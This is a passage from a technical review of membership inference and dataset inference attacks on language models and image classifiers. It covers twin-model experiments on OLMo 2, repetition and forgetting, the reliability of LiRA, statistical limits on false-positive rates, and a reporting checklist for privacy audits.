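The paired documents left out of training also gained, which is a problem in itself. The arXiv papers left out gained 0.0421 nats per token, nearly twice the membership effect of 0.0232 for the papers that went in. Another set of arXiv papers, outside the pairs, gained 0.0440. The Wikipedia pages left out gained 0.0107, and the StackExchange posts left out gained 0.0066.

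The inserted text is the likely cause. Of the 67.3 million inserted tokens, 60.8 million came from arXiv, and a model that trains on more scientific papers becomes better at predicting papers in general. The smaller shifts don't correspond to the number of inserted tokens, so the experiment shows that spillover exists but doesn't give a rule for its size. Differences between the two runs could also contribute. AI2 used 256 GPUs, while Banaei and colleagues used 16 and a different implementation of one of the model's basic operations. But hardware alone is unlikely to have affected arXiv in particular, the source of 90% of the inserted tokens.

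An author who compares a model with a reference and finds that it predicts her paper unusually well may therefore have detected only that it trained on other papers in her field. An average arXiv paper in the experiment has roughly 8,700 tokens, so a paper left out of training became more probable by a factor of about e³⁶⁰. Anyone who assumed that the two models differed only in whether they had trained on the paper would take a likelihood ratio of that size as overwhelming proof that the model had trained on it. Comparing the paper with others left out of training avoids this mistake, because they became more probable too.

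### Forgetting

Banaei and colleagues scored all the documents at 24 points during training, and this changed how they interpreted the final model. At the end of the stage, the effect was about the same for documents inserted early and late, which suggests that the model forgot nothing over up to 45 billion tokens of further training.

Across the checkpoints, each document's effect is zero until the document is inserted, then jumps, then decays. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 steps, the effect peaked at 0.0843 and 21% of the peak survived. For those inserted after step 20,000, it peaked at 0.0217 and 82% survived. Later documents have smaller peaks because mid-training lowers the learning rate steadily to zero, but a larger share of the peak survives because less training follows. These two trends happen to cancel, leaving an effect of about 0.018 in both groups. The checkpoints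 are 1,000 steps apart, so they miss the true peaks, and the real surviving shares are probably lower.

Timing had a different effect in the Hubble models. Wei and colleagues trained six one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each and inserted their texts only during a particular half or quarter of the run. A model that saw the texts only in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end of training, while one that saw them only in the last quarter memorized more than a model that saw them throughout. Wei and colleagues advise developers to place sensitive data early. The OLMo result suggests that this advice depends on the training schedule, because in mid-training early documents left as strong a trace as late ones, so developers would have to test it on their own schedule.

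In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) separated memorized sequences in the Pythia models into rare ones and those with many duplicates. They found that training on other data works against the duplicated sequences and causes forgetting, which would explain why those need so many copies. Forgetting can also reverse. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tracked which email addresses could be extracted from a model during training, and reports that some forgotten addresses became extractable again when later training data shared short word sequences with them.

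### Repetition

For arXiv papers, the effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies.

| Copies | Average effect | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 79% |
| 16 | 0.3281 | – |
| 32 | 0.7258 | 100% |

The attack starts to detect most members between four and eight copies. The true positive rates are imprecise because there are only about 100 pairs at each level from two to 16 copies, and 40 pairs at 32. Even at eight copies, precision would be only 13% if 0.2% of the tested papers were members.

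Inserting a near-duplicate of a document also has some effect on the document's score. In one group of pairs, Banaei and colleagues inserted a paper's LaTeX source and then scored the text extracted from its PDF. The effect was about a third as large as on the LaTeX itself. A tester whose version of a document differs from the one the developer used can therefore expect a weaker signal.

In Hubble, Wei and colleagues found a similar dependence on the number of copies, using only reference-free attacks. On their model with eight billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, the AUC of the loss attack on passages from little-known books was 0.539 with one copy, 0.556 with four, 0.732 with 16 and 0.996 with 64. Invented biographies were easier to detect, with an AUC of 0.897 at 16 copies. With one copy, the best of the four attacks, Min-K%++, had AUCs of 0.545 to 0.580 on the three kinds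 of text they tested.

Hubble also separates the effect of the number of copies from the effect of corpus size, which most studies of repetition cannot do. Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts into runs of 100 and 500 billion tokens, and the model trained on the larger corpus memorized them less at the same number of copies. Eight copies in OLMo's 50-billion-token stage are therefore much more exposure than eight copies in a full pre-training run. Wei and colleagues also found that the larger of their two model sizes memorized texts with fewer copies.

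### After post-training

Banaei and colleagues then put both models through AI2's full post-training recipe with identical data, order and seeds. After supervised fine-tuning, 70% of the average effect remained. Preference tuning raised this to 90%, and 89% remained after reinforcement learning, the stage corresponding to the released OLMo 2 1B Instruct. So a company can't count on post-training to erase the evidence.

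The AUC fell further, from 0.767 to 0.697, because the variation between documents grew. It fell the most for StackExchange posts, from 0.962 to 0.745, and rose slightly for arXiv papers, from 0.718 to 0.737. The correlation between a pair's effect before and after post-training was only 0.32, so a document that stands out in the base model may not stand out in the assistant built from it.

### Limits of the experiment

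These results come from one stage of training in a single one-billion-parameter model. The inserted documents were followed by at most 50 billion tokens of training, whereas a page from the start of OLMo 2 1B's pre-training was followed by about four trillion. "Seen once" means seen once during mid-training, at that stage's learning rates. The results therefore don't show how strong a trace one page leaves after a full pre-training run.

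The design partly favors the attacker, because each inserted document starts at the beginning of a chunk, where scoring starts, while most documents in ordinary training do not. The experiment inserted thousands of documents together, so it estimates the effect of membership when all of them are added, not the effect of adding one document to an otherwise identical run. Some of the variation that makes the attack fail may come from the other insertions. A twin model whose training data lacked only the document being tested might allow better detection.

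Banaei and colleagues planned only the plain comparison with the reference before they saw the data, so the standardized score, the separate thresholds, the forgetting curves, the post-training comparison and the results on collections are exploratory. They tested only attacks that use token probabilities. Combining the twin with Min-K% raised the AUC to 0.816, and an attack that uses gradients or internal activations might do better still.

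### From one document to a collection

The variation that hides one document averages out over many. Suppose someone has n matched pairs and tests whether the average difference is above zero. For a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, she needs roughly

n = ((1.64 + 0.84) / (0.0221 / 0.0309))² ≈ 12,

where 1.64 and 0.84 are the normal quantiles for the two chances. Banaei and colleagues arrive at 13 pairs and confirmed this by repeatedly drawing 13 pairs from their data, of which 81% gave a positive test. With the standardized score, seven pairs are enough.

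They also dropped the pairing and compared the average score of m random members with that of m random non-members. The AUC rose from 0.767 for single documents to 0.949 for 10 and 0.990 for 20. With the published checkpoint as the reference, the AUC for 10 documents was only 0.771.

These numbers depend on the comparison set. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, all left out of training. The test wrongly declared the papers members in more than 99.9% of trials. The papers had gained 0.0355 more per token than the posts from spillover alone. Averaging reduces the random variation between documents but not the difference between two kinds of document, so a larger collection makes the wrong answer more certain. An author's test is sound only if she also has comparable papers that the developer did not use, however many papers she tests.

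### Dataset inference

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, developed a test for collections that needs no reference model trained for the purpose. It works as follows:

1. The claimant supplies a suspect set, such as passages from her published books, and a validation set of similar text that the developer cannot have seen, such as unpublished drafts. She splits each set in two.
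2. For every text in the first halves, the tester computes 52 membership scores, including the loss, Min-K%, zlib and the effects of small changes to the text.
3. A linear regression learns which combination of scores best tells the suspect texts from the validation texts.
4. The tester applies this combination to the second halves and runs a t-test on whether the suspect texts look more like members.

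The test uses a regression because a score that did well on one part of the Pile often fell below chance on another. On the largest Pythia model, with 1,000 texts per set, the test detected training on all 20 parts of the Pile with p-values below 0.1, and often far below. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough. The test worked better on larger models and on models whose training data contained duplicates. When Maini and colleagues compared two halves of the held-out data with each other, none of the 20 comparisons gave a false positive.

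A threshold of 0.1 should produce about two false alarms in 20 by chance, so this record is reassuring for randomly divided data. But if the two sets differ in age, quality or subject, the regression in step 3 also detects those differences, and the t-test doesn't show whether training caused the difference it measures.

### Longer texts and larger collections

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, turned this method into an ordinary membership attack and measured its AUC for units from a sentence to 500 documents. They split each text into passages that fit into the model, combined several reference-free scores for each passage, and compared the set of passage scores with scores from known non-members. These are the AUCs for the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters:

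| Unit | arXiv | Wikipedia | Hacker News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence (43 tokens on average) | 0.501 | 0.507 | 0.500 |
| Passage (up to 2,048 tokens) | 0.528 | 0.523 | 0.511 |
| Document | 0.697 | 0.560 | 0.513 |
| Collection of 500 documents | 0.943 | 0.844 | 0.709 |

Averaging scores over many texts can separate members from non-members better than scoring one text. If the scores of n texts are independent and normally distributed, an AUC of A for one text becomes Φ(√n × Φ⁻¹(A)) for averages over n, where Φ is the normal distribution function. For 500 texts, an AUC of 0.51 rises to 0.71 and one of 0.53 to 0.95. Measured results are lower. Puerto and colleagues report that a passage AUC of 0.51 led to collection AUCs between 0.5 and 0.65, and one of 0.53 to between 0.6 and 0.9. They conclude that pooling is worthwhile only when the passage AUC is above 0.51. Pooling 500 documents gave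 an AUC of only 0.497 on GitHub code, where passages scored at chance, and 0.550 on general web pages.

The results are also unstable. The standard deviation over five random seeds was 0.34 for Hacker News, which makes the 0.709 nearly meaningless. The Pile has only about 4,800 held-out arXiv documents, so the 1,000 test collections overlapped, and any accidental difference between the two pools of documents affected all of them. On arXiv, the AUC for whole documents was 0.697 on this model but 0.523 on the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The attack also learns how to combine its scores from 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members, but an author trying to find out whether a company used her work has no known members.

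Further training on a small data set leaves a much stronger trace. When Puerto and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model for four more passes on held-out Wikipedia articles, collections of 500 reached 0.997, although single passages stayed at 0.577. On a model fine-tuned to answer questions step by step, single questions reached 0.793 and sets of 20 reached 0.993. The method still classified a set as members when a fifth of its questions were non-members. A positive result for a collection therefore doesn't establish that the developer trained on any particular document in it.

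### Collections outside the laboratory

People who check whether a model has trained on a public benchmark face this problem because the obvious comparison set is another part of the same benchmark. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested this approach on the instruction-following versions of OLMo 2 with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. OLMo 2 trained on the training questions of GSM8K but not on those of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, or DROP, a test of reading comprehension. Dataset inference, with each benchmark's test questions as the comparison set, correctly indicated that all three models had trained on GSM8K, but wrongly indicated that they had also trained on MMLU and DROP.

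That makes 12 correct answers out of 18, while always answering "not trained" would have given 15. This is probably because a benchmark's training and test questions differ in difficulty or style. The method also missed real training on a set of medical exam questions, failing to detect the training questions in any of the seven medical models that Zarzecki and colleagues tested. Across three methods and 25 models, 201 of 335 answers were correct.

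Another method tries to do without a natural comparison set. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that even a small difference between blog posts caused many false positives, and pointed out that a dishonest claimant could deliberately choose an unsuitable comparison set. It instead has a language model write the comparison texts, then tests whether membership scores separate real from generated texts better than the text alone does. Zarzecki and colleagues found that this takes a lot of data. With 2,000 texts per set, a classifier that saw only the text told real from generated text with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90, and 12 of 32 answers were right. With the original large generated sets, the text-only AUCs were close to 0.55, and 23 of 32 answers were right.

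A developer can avoid having to find a comparison set by randomly setting aside some of a publisher's articles before training, but an outside claimant must find one afterwards. Maini and colleagues suggest using unpublished drafts, but these are a doubtful choice because, as Zhang and colleagues argue, a final version may differ from its drafts in quality, and publication spreads its content across the web.

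## Whether two attacks can be compared reliably

A claimant who has found a fair comparison set still has to choose an attack, and published success rates are a poor guide. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) repeated LiRA's original experiment on CIFAR-10 and identified 10.3% of the members at an FPR of 0.1%. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also ran LiRA on CIFAR-10 and identified 0.5% at the same FPR. Both figures are correct, but the experiments differed. The first attack used 256 reference models and the second used 20, the target classifiers had different architectures, and they were trained on about 25,000 and 15,000 pictures respectively. A reader who compared either figure with another attack's figure from a third paper would therefore learn very little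 about the attacks.

### Training practice and thresholds

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues tested how much LiRA's reputation depends on the models that researchers usually attack. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, about 52,000 pictures of traffic signs, and about 197,000 shopping records. For each dataset, they trained one version of the classifiers much as LiRA's inventors had. They trained a second version with stronger regularization, which means precautions against overfitting, such as more varied distortions of the training pictures and a heavier penalty on large weights. For the picture datasets, they also trained a third version by transfer learning, starting from a network already trained on a large general picture collection. This version needed only five more passes through the training data.

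For each version they trained 256 models, each on a random half of the data. Every model served once as the target, with the others as reference models.

| Data | Training | Test accuracy | Test loss divided by training loss | LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Regularized | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Regularized, with transfer | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |
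| CIFAR-100 | Original | 69.3% | 10.2 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Regularized | 68.2% | 1.5 | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Regularized, with transfer | 83.6% | 1.8 | 2.4% |
| Traffic signs | Original | 98.7% | 1.4 | 0.3% |
| Traffic signs | Regularized, with transfer | 98.9% | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| Shopping records | Original | 94.9% | 1.7 | 4.5% |
| Shopping records | Regularized | 93.2% | 1.2 | 0.8% |

Regularization lowered accuracy by at most two points, and transfer learning raised it. The original CIFAR-10 classifier's loss is 71 times as high on new pictures as on training pictures, and LiRA exploits that difference in confidence. The classifier looks only mildly overfitted if one compares its accuracy on training pictures (99.9%) with its accuracy on new ones.

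The better-trained models probably leak less, in which case results on the original ones exaggerate the risk from a carefully trained classifier. That would be a difference between the targets, and LiRA may be measuring both kinds correctly. But training practice can also change which attack performs better. One version of LiRA estimates the spread of scores separately for each record, and another uses a common spread for all of them. On the original CIFAR-10 classifiers, the separate estimates did better, with a TPR of 10.3% against 9.1%. On the regularized ones, the common spread did better, with 3.5% against 2.7%.

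Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues suggest the ratio of test loss to training loss as an indicator of risk that takes little compute, because it rose with LiRA's success across 41 configurations. In the table, the ratio distinguishes the two badly overfitted classifiers from the others but doesn't correctly rank the others by leakage. The original shopping classifier has a ratio of 1.7 and leaks more than the regularized CIFAR-10 classifier, whose ratio is 1.9.

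The TPRs above rest on a convenience that no outside attacker has. Researchers usually set the threshold on the target's own scores, using the very membership labels that the attack is supposed to guess. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues also tried a threshold that an attacker could compute, the median of the thresholds that suited the other 255 models. They aimed at an FPR of 0.001%. A CIFAR-10 target has about 25,000 non-members, so this allows a quarter of one false alarm. A threshold set on the target's own scores therefore has to exclude every non-member, and the precision is 100% at any base rate, by construction. Thresholds from the reference models gave these average precisions:

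| Data | Training | Precision if 10% are members | Precision if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Regularized | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Regularized, with transfer | 70.8% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Regularized | 93.7% | 70.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Regularized, with transfer | 89.5% | 64.6% |
| Traffic signs | Original | 71.8% | 59.1% |
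| Traffic signs | Regularized, with transfer | 32.5% | 26.2% |
| Shopping records | Original | 98.8% | 89.9% |
| Shopping records | Regularized | 81.1% | 57.7% |

The results behind these averages vary widely. For the regularized CIFAR-10 classifiers, the 66.5% average has a standard deviation of 35 points. On an average target, the attack flags about 56 of the 25,000 members. Its precision is 100% if it flags no non-members, but a single flagged non-member lowers precision to 36% at a base rate of 1%.

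The same classifiers had an average FPR of 0.033% with a standard deviation of 0.466%. Those two numbers would result if the threshold failed on a single target, with an FPR of about 7.5%, and worked on the other 255. Pooling the flags from all the targets gives a precision of only about 6% at a base rate of 1%. The version of LiRA with a common spread showed no such failure, and its average precision was 80%. An attacker with one target can't tell whether the threshold fails on it.

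The results at an FPR of 0.1% are more stable, since each threshold is based on about 25 false positives. With reference thresholds and a base rate of 10%, precision on CIFAR-10 was 92% for the original classifiers, 73% for the regularized ones and 37% with transfer learning. At a base rate of 1%, it was 51%, 22% and 5%. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues tested only small and moderate-sized classifiers, not large generative models. The numbers shouldn't carry over to language models, but the difficulty of reusing a threshold very probably does, since loss thresholds also failed to transfer between kinds of text on Pythia and on fine-tuned Olmo models.

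### Whether a second run names the same records

To test repeatability, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues ran the whole CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with the regularized recipe, changing only the random seeds. Hayes and colleagues, by contrast, retrained 127 language models but kept one set of reference models throughout. In each of the 12 runs, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues ranked all 50,000 pictures by vulnerability, measured as the gap between a picture's typical likelihood ratio in models that trained on it and in models that did not.

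The rankings agree fairly well overall. The rank correlation between two runs averaged about 0.84, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. They agree much less at the top, where an auditor would look first.

| Most vulnerable share | Pictures per run | In both of two runs, out of those in either | In all 12 runs, out of those in any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 26 of 74 | 6 of 158 (3.8%) |
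| 1% | 500 | 330 of 670 | 134 of 1,153 (11.6%) |
| 10% | 5,000 | 4,157 of 5,843 | 2,633 of 7,851 (33.5%) |

The 3.8% makes the runs look less consistent than they are. Twelve random selections of 50 pictures would have none in common and would include about 600 different pictures in total. Agreement among 12 runs is also a much stricter test than agreement between two. Of the pictures that made the top 0.1% in some run but not in another, 93% were still in the top 2.1% of the run where they fell short. A single run is therefore decent evidence that a picture belongs to a vulnerable group, but poor evidence about which 50 pictures are the most exposed.

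Flagging by threshold is less stable than ranking. At an FPR of 0.001%, the 12 runs together flagged 4,833 pictures as members, but only 367 of those appeared in every run. When Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues instead took the top 2.24% of each ranking, the runs had 368 pictures in common out of 2,280. Ranking therefore left the number of pictures shared by all runs almost unchanged and more than halved the number flagged in only some runs. Agreement fell when the settings changed as well as the seeds, and the flagged sets from 16 runs with four configurations had only 2.5% in common.

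A developer who wants to protect the riskiest records can select a large share of the top-ranked records or combine several runs. Combining runs takes a lot of computing time even for small classifiers. Training one set of 256 models took 29 hours, so training 12 sets would take about two weeks.

### Whether two attacks find the same members

Wang, Zhang and colleagues, who are a different group from the one behind CheckMIABench, held the target model fixed and varied the attacker. They ran seven attacks, including the plain loss attack, Shokri and colleagues' original method, LiRA, and an attack that follows a record's loss over the course of an imitation of the target's training. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which for two sets A and B is

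J(A, B) = (number of records in both) / (number of records in at least one).

The Jaccard similarity, J, of the sets of members that two attacks find is the number of members found by both divided by the number found by at least one. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. If two attacks each find 1,000 members and 500 of these are the same, J is 500/1,500, or 0.33. For comparison, two attacks that each flagged a random fifth of the members would have a J of about 0.11.

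One experiment ran each attack six times on the same data with different seeds, setting the threshold at a false positive rate of 10% each time. The average Jaccard index between two runs of the same attack was below 0.4, except for the plain loss attack, which involves no randomness and always gives the same answer. Most of the variation came from how the attacker's data was divided and shuffled among the reference models. Starting the reference models from different random weights changed the index by at most 0.05, and using more of them helped only slightly.

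Wang and colleagues compared different attacks using six runs of each. For the members that each attack found in at least one run, J between two attacks was mostly below 0.4. For the members that each found in all six runs, it was mostly below 0.1. LiRA agreed best with an attack that uses the same kind of reference models, and the plain loss attack agreed with none of the others. Attacks disagreed more at lower FPRs, so the members that one attack flags most confidently are nearly all different from those that another flags most confidently. Most attacks consistently found fewer than 10 of the 15,000 members at an FPR of 0.1%, and fewer than 50 at 1%.

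Attacks can find different members partly because they use different evidence. Wang and colleagues ran one attack with the target model's top one, top three and top ten class scores. It found noticeably different members with only the top score than with the top three, while the top three and the top ten gave similar results.

An audit with a single attack can understate leakage. Suppose a company has deleted 1,000 customers' records and wants to check whether its model has forgotten them. One attack identifies 100 of the customers, and the company reports 10%. Another attack identifies 80, including 20 of the same customers. The model has exposed at least 160 people, so the second attack is worth running even though it identifies fewer.

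Taking everything that any attack flags would also collect every attack's false alarms. In their best methods, Wang and colleagues therefore first demand agreement within an attack, either from all six runs or from a majority. They then flag a record if any of four attacks passes that test. They compared the results with the best single run at the same FPR:

| Data | Best single AUC | All six runs agree | Majority of runs | Best single TPR at 0.1% FPR | All six runs agree | Majority of runs |
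|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.635 | 0.863 | 0.858 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.852 | 0.978 | 0.961 | 4.2% | 28.0% | 20.8% |
| CINIC-10 (a larger relative of CIFAR-10) | 0.673 | 0.807 | 0.865 | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

The gains on the first two data sets are large and come mostly from combining different attacks rather than repeating one. They may be somewhat overstated, because Wang and colleagues set every threshold with the target's true membership labels, a practice that Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues criticize. An auditor inside the company has those labels, but an outside attacker does not and would lose some of the gain.

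It is harder to tell whether the attacks disagree because they detect different things or because each of them is noisy. Twenty reference models are few for LiRA. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues cite work in which LiRA, given enough reference models, detected nearly every record that its competitors flagged at an FPR of 0.1%. If that holds generally, an auditor who can train enough reference models for LiRA gains little from adding other attacks. Six runs with 20 models each would then partly be an indirect way of using 120. This makes no practical difference yet for large language models, because nobody can train that many reference models, and auditors have only the attacks that need less compute.

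Combining scores does not always improve an attack either. In tests by Banaei and colleagues, adding Min-K% to the comparison with the twin helped, but adding Min-K%++ lowered the AUC from 0.767 to 0.665.

### How many non-members a low false-positive rate needs

Much of the apparent difference between attacks is too small for the test to measure. For example, if a tester has 100 non-members and wants a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold must let exactly one non-member through. The threshold therefore lies between the two highest non-member scores, so only two texts determine it.

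Even if the tester chose a threshold whose true FPR was exactly 1%, a fresh set of 100 non-members would produce no false alarms 37% of the time, one 37% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time. A threshold with a true FPR of 3% would produce at most one false alarm in about one test in five. A tester who sees one false alarm in 100 therefore can't tell whether the rate is 1% or 3%. The difference matters because, with a TPR of 10% and a base rate of 1%, precision is 9% at an FPR of 1% but 3% at an FPR of 3%.

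The random error in a count of k false alarms is about √k, so the relative error in the FPR is about 1/√k.

| Non-members | False alarms allowed at 1% FPR | Relative error | False alarms allowed at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 32% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 3% | 100 |

Several language-model results are near the limit of this resolution. In the repetition experiment of Banaei and colleagues, the single highest non-member score set the 1% threshold at eight or more copies, so the TPR of 79% at eight copies shows that detection is easy but does not measure precisely how easy. In OLMo-Detect, Shi and colleagues have between 113 and 1,040 non-members for each kind of data. They sensibly report the TPR at an FPR of 5% instead of 1%, but for the smallest set even that threshold depends on about five texts.

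A small comparison set can also make a good attack look useless. Banaei and colleagues drew up their list of members by comparing each candidate with 3,865 non-members, so the smallest possible p-value was 1 in 3,866. With so many candidates, the procedure could name anyone as a member only if at least ten candidates in a pool scored above all 3,865 non-members. This may be part of why the plain comparison produced an empty list.

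The AUC is easier to estimate because it uses every text, but it still has sampling error. For an AUC near 0.5, measured on n members and n non-members, the standard error is about √(1/(6n)). On CheckMIABench, Wang and colleagues used 1,000 of each, which gives a standard error of about 0.013. Their loss attack on the smallest Pythia model had an AUC of 0.513, one standard error above chance. The 95% interval runs from 0.487 to 0.539, and an attack with no signal would reach an AUC at least this high about one time in six.

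The AUC of 0.513 is therefore not evidence of leakage or of its absence. If the true AUC were 0.513, a tester would need about 6,100 texts on each side for an 80% chance of detecting it. Duan and colleagues used 10,000 on each side of their test on the whole Pile, and their loss attack on the largest Pythia model also had an AUC of 0.513. With that many texts, 0.513 is about three standard errors above chance, so the difference in their test is small but probably real.

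Running many tests also makes it more likely that some result is due to chance. On CheckMIABench, the MoPe attack caught 2.5% of members at an FPR of 1% on the smallest model, which is 25 texts where chance would give 10. An attack with no signal would do that well in about 0.8% of tests. But Wang and colleagues ran six attacks on five models, and if the 30 tests were independent and no attack had any signal, at least one would do this well about one time in five. MoPe's weaker results on the larger models also suggest that this result was luck.

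### Rankings that reverse

Some reversals in ranking come from the choice of metric. On the original CIFAR-10 classifiers, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues found that a plain threshold on the model's score had an AUC of 0.600, compared with 0.556 for offline LiRA. But at an FPR of 0.1%, the plain threshold caught 0.1% of members, no more than chance, while offline LiRA caught 3.3%. The ranking also reverses in the OLMo 2 experiment when the reference is a model retrained in a different order. Standardizing each document's score lowered the AUC from 0.745 to 0.725 but raised the TPR at an FPR of 1% from 3.7% to 8.1%.

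The conflicting results for Min-K% and Min-K%++ are harder to explain, because both sets of results use the AUC. Min-K%++ differs from Min-K% by correcting each token's score for the model's uncertainty.

| Attack | OLMo-Detect, average | OLMo 2 pairs matched for difficulty | CheckMIABench, OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-K% | 0.66 | 0.527 | 0.504 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.56 | 0.559 | 0.490 |
| Zlib | 0.68 | 0.517 | 0.499 |

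The last column does not help compare the attacks, because all three values are within one standard error of 0.5. The other two columns contradict each other, and this is unlikely to be due to chance. With 4,832 pairs, the difference of 0.032 in the middle column is about four times its standard error, even if we treat the two scores as independent.

Shi and colleagues suggest that correcting each token's score for difficulty removes part of the membership signal. Banaei and colleagues reply that OLMo-Detect matches members and non-members on quality, date and vocabulary but not on difficulty. If the members happen to be easier to predict, that difference improves the measured performance of an uncorrected score such as Min-K% but not that of a corrected one.

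Both explanations probably hold, for different data. Shi and colleagues' own results by stage point that way. On pre-training text, Min-K% leads by only 0.06, with 0.57 against 0.51, and a modest difference in difficulty could produce that. On mid-training data it leads by 0.19, and the lead widens with model size:

| Parameters of OLMo 2 | Min-K%, mid-training data | Min-K%++, mid-training data |
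|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 7 billion | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 13 billion | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 32 billion | 0.81 | 0.56 |

The mid-training test texts are the same at every size, so a fixed difference in difficulty can't easily explain a lead that doubles. The developers trained the larger models on the mid-training mathematics for up to ten passes, and heavy repetition could well hurt Min-K%++. Suppose the model gives nonzero probability to only two next tokens, with probability p for the correct one. The corrected score for that token is √((1 − p)/p). When training raises p from 0.80 to 0.99, the score falls from 0.5 to 0.1, while the uncorrected log-probability rises, as it should. The correction therefore weakens the signal on text that the model has almost memorized.

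The OLMo 2 pairs test documents that the model saw only once. The correction helps here, but nearly all of the advantage comes from arXiv papers, where Min-K%++ had an AUC of 0.613 against 0.537 for Min-K%. On StackExchange posts the two were about level, at 0.525 and 0.513. An auditor who suspects that a model saw a curated set many times has some reason to prefer Min-K%. For documents seen once, Min-K%++ ranks better, but neither attack is useful in practice, since they detect 1.5% and 1.3% of members at an FPR of 1%.

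Zlib fell from first place partly for a similar reason. Its 0.68 in OLMo-Detect is an average over stages, and it scored 0.59 on pre-training text, the only kind in CheckMIABench. The other cause is that the name "Zlib" covers different formulas. The original divides the average loss per token by the compressed size, while Banaei and colleagues used a variant that divides the total loss by the compressed size. For example, two texts might both have a loss of 2.0 per token, but one has 100 tokens that compress to 200 bytes and the other has 1,000 tokens that compress to 2,000 bytes. The original formula gives 0.01 for the short text and 0.001 for the long one, so the long text looks much more like a member. The variant gives 1.0 for both. If the lengths of members and non-members are distributed differently, the two formulas can produce different rankings on the same data.

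Testers can check for a difference in difficulty by scoring the texts with a model that trained on neither group. Banaei and colleagues did this with a set of papers in which the inserted documents came from LaTeX source and the held-out ones from PDF files. The attack had an AUC of 0.627, but the twin, which had trained on none of the papers, separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.84. When they scored both groups in the same format, the twin's AUC fell to 0.48 for LaTeX and 0.47 for PDF. The same check on OLMo-Detect's pre-training texts would show how much of Min-K%'s lead on them comes from easier members. The check would be harder for the mathematics problems, because few recent models were trained without such a popular benchmark.

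### A reporting checklist

Most of the items below require only more scoring and fuller tables, with no extra training. Where several studies suggest versions of the same practice, the list gives the one that seems most useful for comparing attacks.

1. **The target.** Give the number of passes over the data, the accuracy on training and test records, and the ratio of test loss to training loss, as Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues recommend. A very low ratio can also mean that the model has hardly learned anything, so readers need the test loss itself too.
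2. **The test set.** Say how members and non-members were chosen, and give the scores of a blind baseline and of a model that trained on neither group.
3. **The attack.** Write out the formula and the settings, and state how many reference models it used and how they differ from the target.
4. **The threshold.** Say which model's scores set it. If the attack is meant to represent an outsider, set it on reference models and report the FPR that resulted, since this can differ from the one intended.
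5. **The count behind each FPR.** Give the number of non-members and the number of false alarms that fixed the threshold. About 10,000 non-members are needed to know an FPR of 1% to within a tenth of its value, and 100,000 for an FPR of 0.1%.
6. **Precision.** Report it at several base rates, including 10% and 1%, and say whether it is an average over models or comes from pooled flags.
7. **Uncertainty.** Give an interval for each AUC. To compare two attacks, run both on the same texts and give an interval for the difference, with the number of attacks and models tried.
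8. **Repeatability.** Repeat the attack with several seeds and report how far the flagged sets overlap. If that is too expensive, publish a ranking and describe it as a ranking.
9. **More than one attack.** This matters most when the conclusion is that a model or a defense is safe. Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose at least several runs of several attacks, and two attacks that use the same reference models cost little more than one.
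10. **The kind of claim.** Banaei and colleagues propose that papers which report only an AUC describe their result as one about collections. A claim about a single document should come with the TPR at a low FPR and the precision at a stated base rate, separately for each kind of text.

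## Whether membership scores track other kinds of leakage

A membership result that meets every item on this checklist still measures only one kind of leakage. Developers often worry more that a user will extract a customer's phone number or a page of a novel from the model. Membership scores help them find the records at risk of extraction only if the two kinds of leakage tend to affect the same records.

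### Extracting the highest-scoring records

In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes and colleagues tested whether membership scores track verbatim extraction in their 140-million-parameter model. They took the 1,000 records with the highest LiRA scores, 713 of which were members. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each record and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50.

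They report these probabilities as negative logarithms. The easiest continuation had a value of about 5, which is a probability of e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.0067. An attacker who samples from the model n times gets it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0067)ⁿ, so a 90% chance requires

n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.0067) ≈ 340 attempts.

That is feasible, and an attacker who always takes the model's most likely next token might need only one attempt. But most of the continuations had a probability of around 10⁻⁴⁴, which is too low for any realistic number of attempts to produce them.

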